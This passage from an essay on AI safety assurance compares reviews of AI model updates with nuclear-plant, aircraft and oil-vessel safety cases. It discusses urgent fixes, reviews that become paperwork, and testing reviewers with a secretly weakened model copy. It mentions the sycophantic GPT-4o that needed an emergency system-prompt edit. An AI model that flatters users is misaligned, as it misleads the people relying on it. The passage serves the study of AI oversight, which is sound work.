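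A developer could hide earlier losses by adopting a new baseline. To prevent this, it could publish the latest version's results against the old baseline and explain why it replaced that baseline.

### Cost and urgent repairs

Full reassessments take time, and staff may rush them if they come too often. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval for this reason. Plants partly address the problem by using simpler checks to decide where they need more thorough ones, as E.ON plans to do with its annual questionnaire. An AI developer could do the same by running automatic tests after every update and holding a one-day discussion of the register every few months. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* suggests staying on one exact version and running any new version alongside it before relying on the new one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes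 labelling each piece of evidence with the cost of renewing it, so that the developer can plan the work by cost and importance to safety.

Requiring a full review before every update would sometimes prolong a danger. It would have delayed OpenAI's emergency edit to the system prompt of the sycophantic GPT-4o, for example. Developers could allow urgent changes after a brief check if they enter each one in the register and withdraw it unless reviewers approve it within, say, two weeks. Plants already set end dates for temporary modifications. Restoring an earlier version that has passed a full assessment is often the safer choice, because the developer has evidence about how it behaves.

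Staff under pressure to release updates may start calling ordinary ones urgent. The register would show how often this happens, and a high number could itself trigger a review.

### Reviews that become paperwork

The Nimrod's safety case was a review of the whole aircraft, but it failed to identify the danger. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team prepared it between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. By then all three dangerous design features had been in place for more than ten years. The reviewers could have found the danger by examining the aircraft as it stood, without predicting how a future modification would interact with the duct.

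Haddon-Cave concluded that they missed it because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was safe, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Goff and Holroyd quote him calling the safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful".

Independent review is a common remedy, but it can fail, as it did with the Nimrod's safety case, which had an independent adviser. In 2025, HSE found a similar weakness on floating oil vessels, where independent checks often confirmed only that maintenance and testing had taken place, not that the safety equipment was in good condition. Reviewers of an AI model could make the same mistake by checking that the register is complete and that every test has run, without asking whether the results show that the model is safe.

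AI developers can test their reviewers in a way that aircraft manufacturers can't, by training a copy of the model to be slightly less safe and submitting it for review without saying what they have done. If the reviewers approve it, they are likely to miss a real decline of the same size. The developer should also submit unaltered copies, so that reviewers can't pass the test by rejecting everything.
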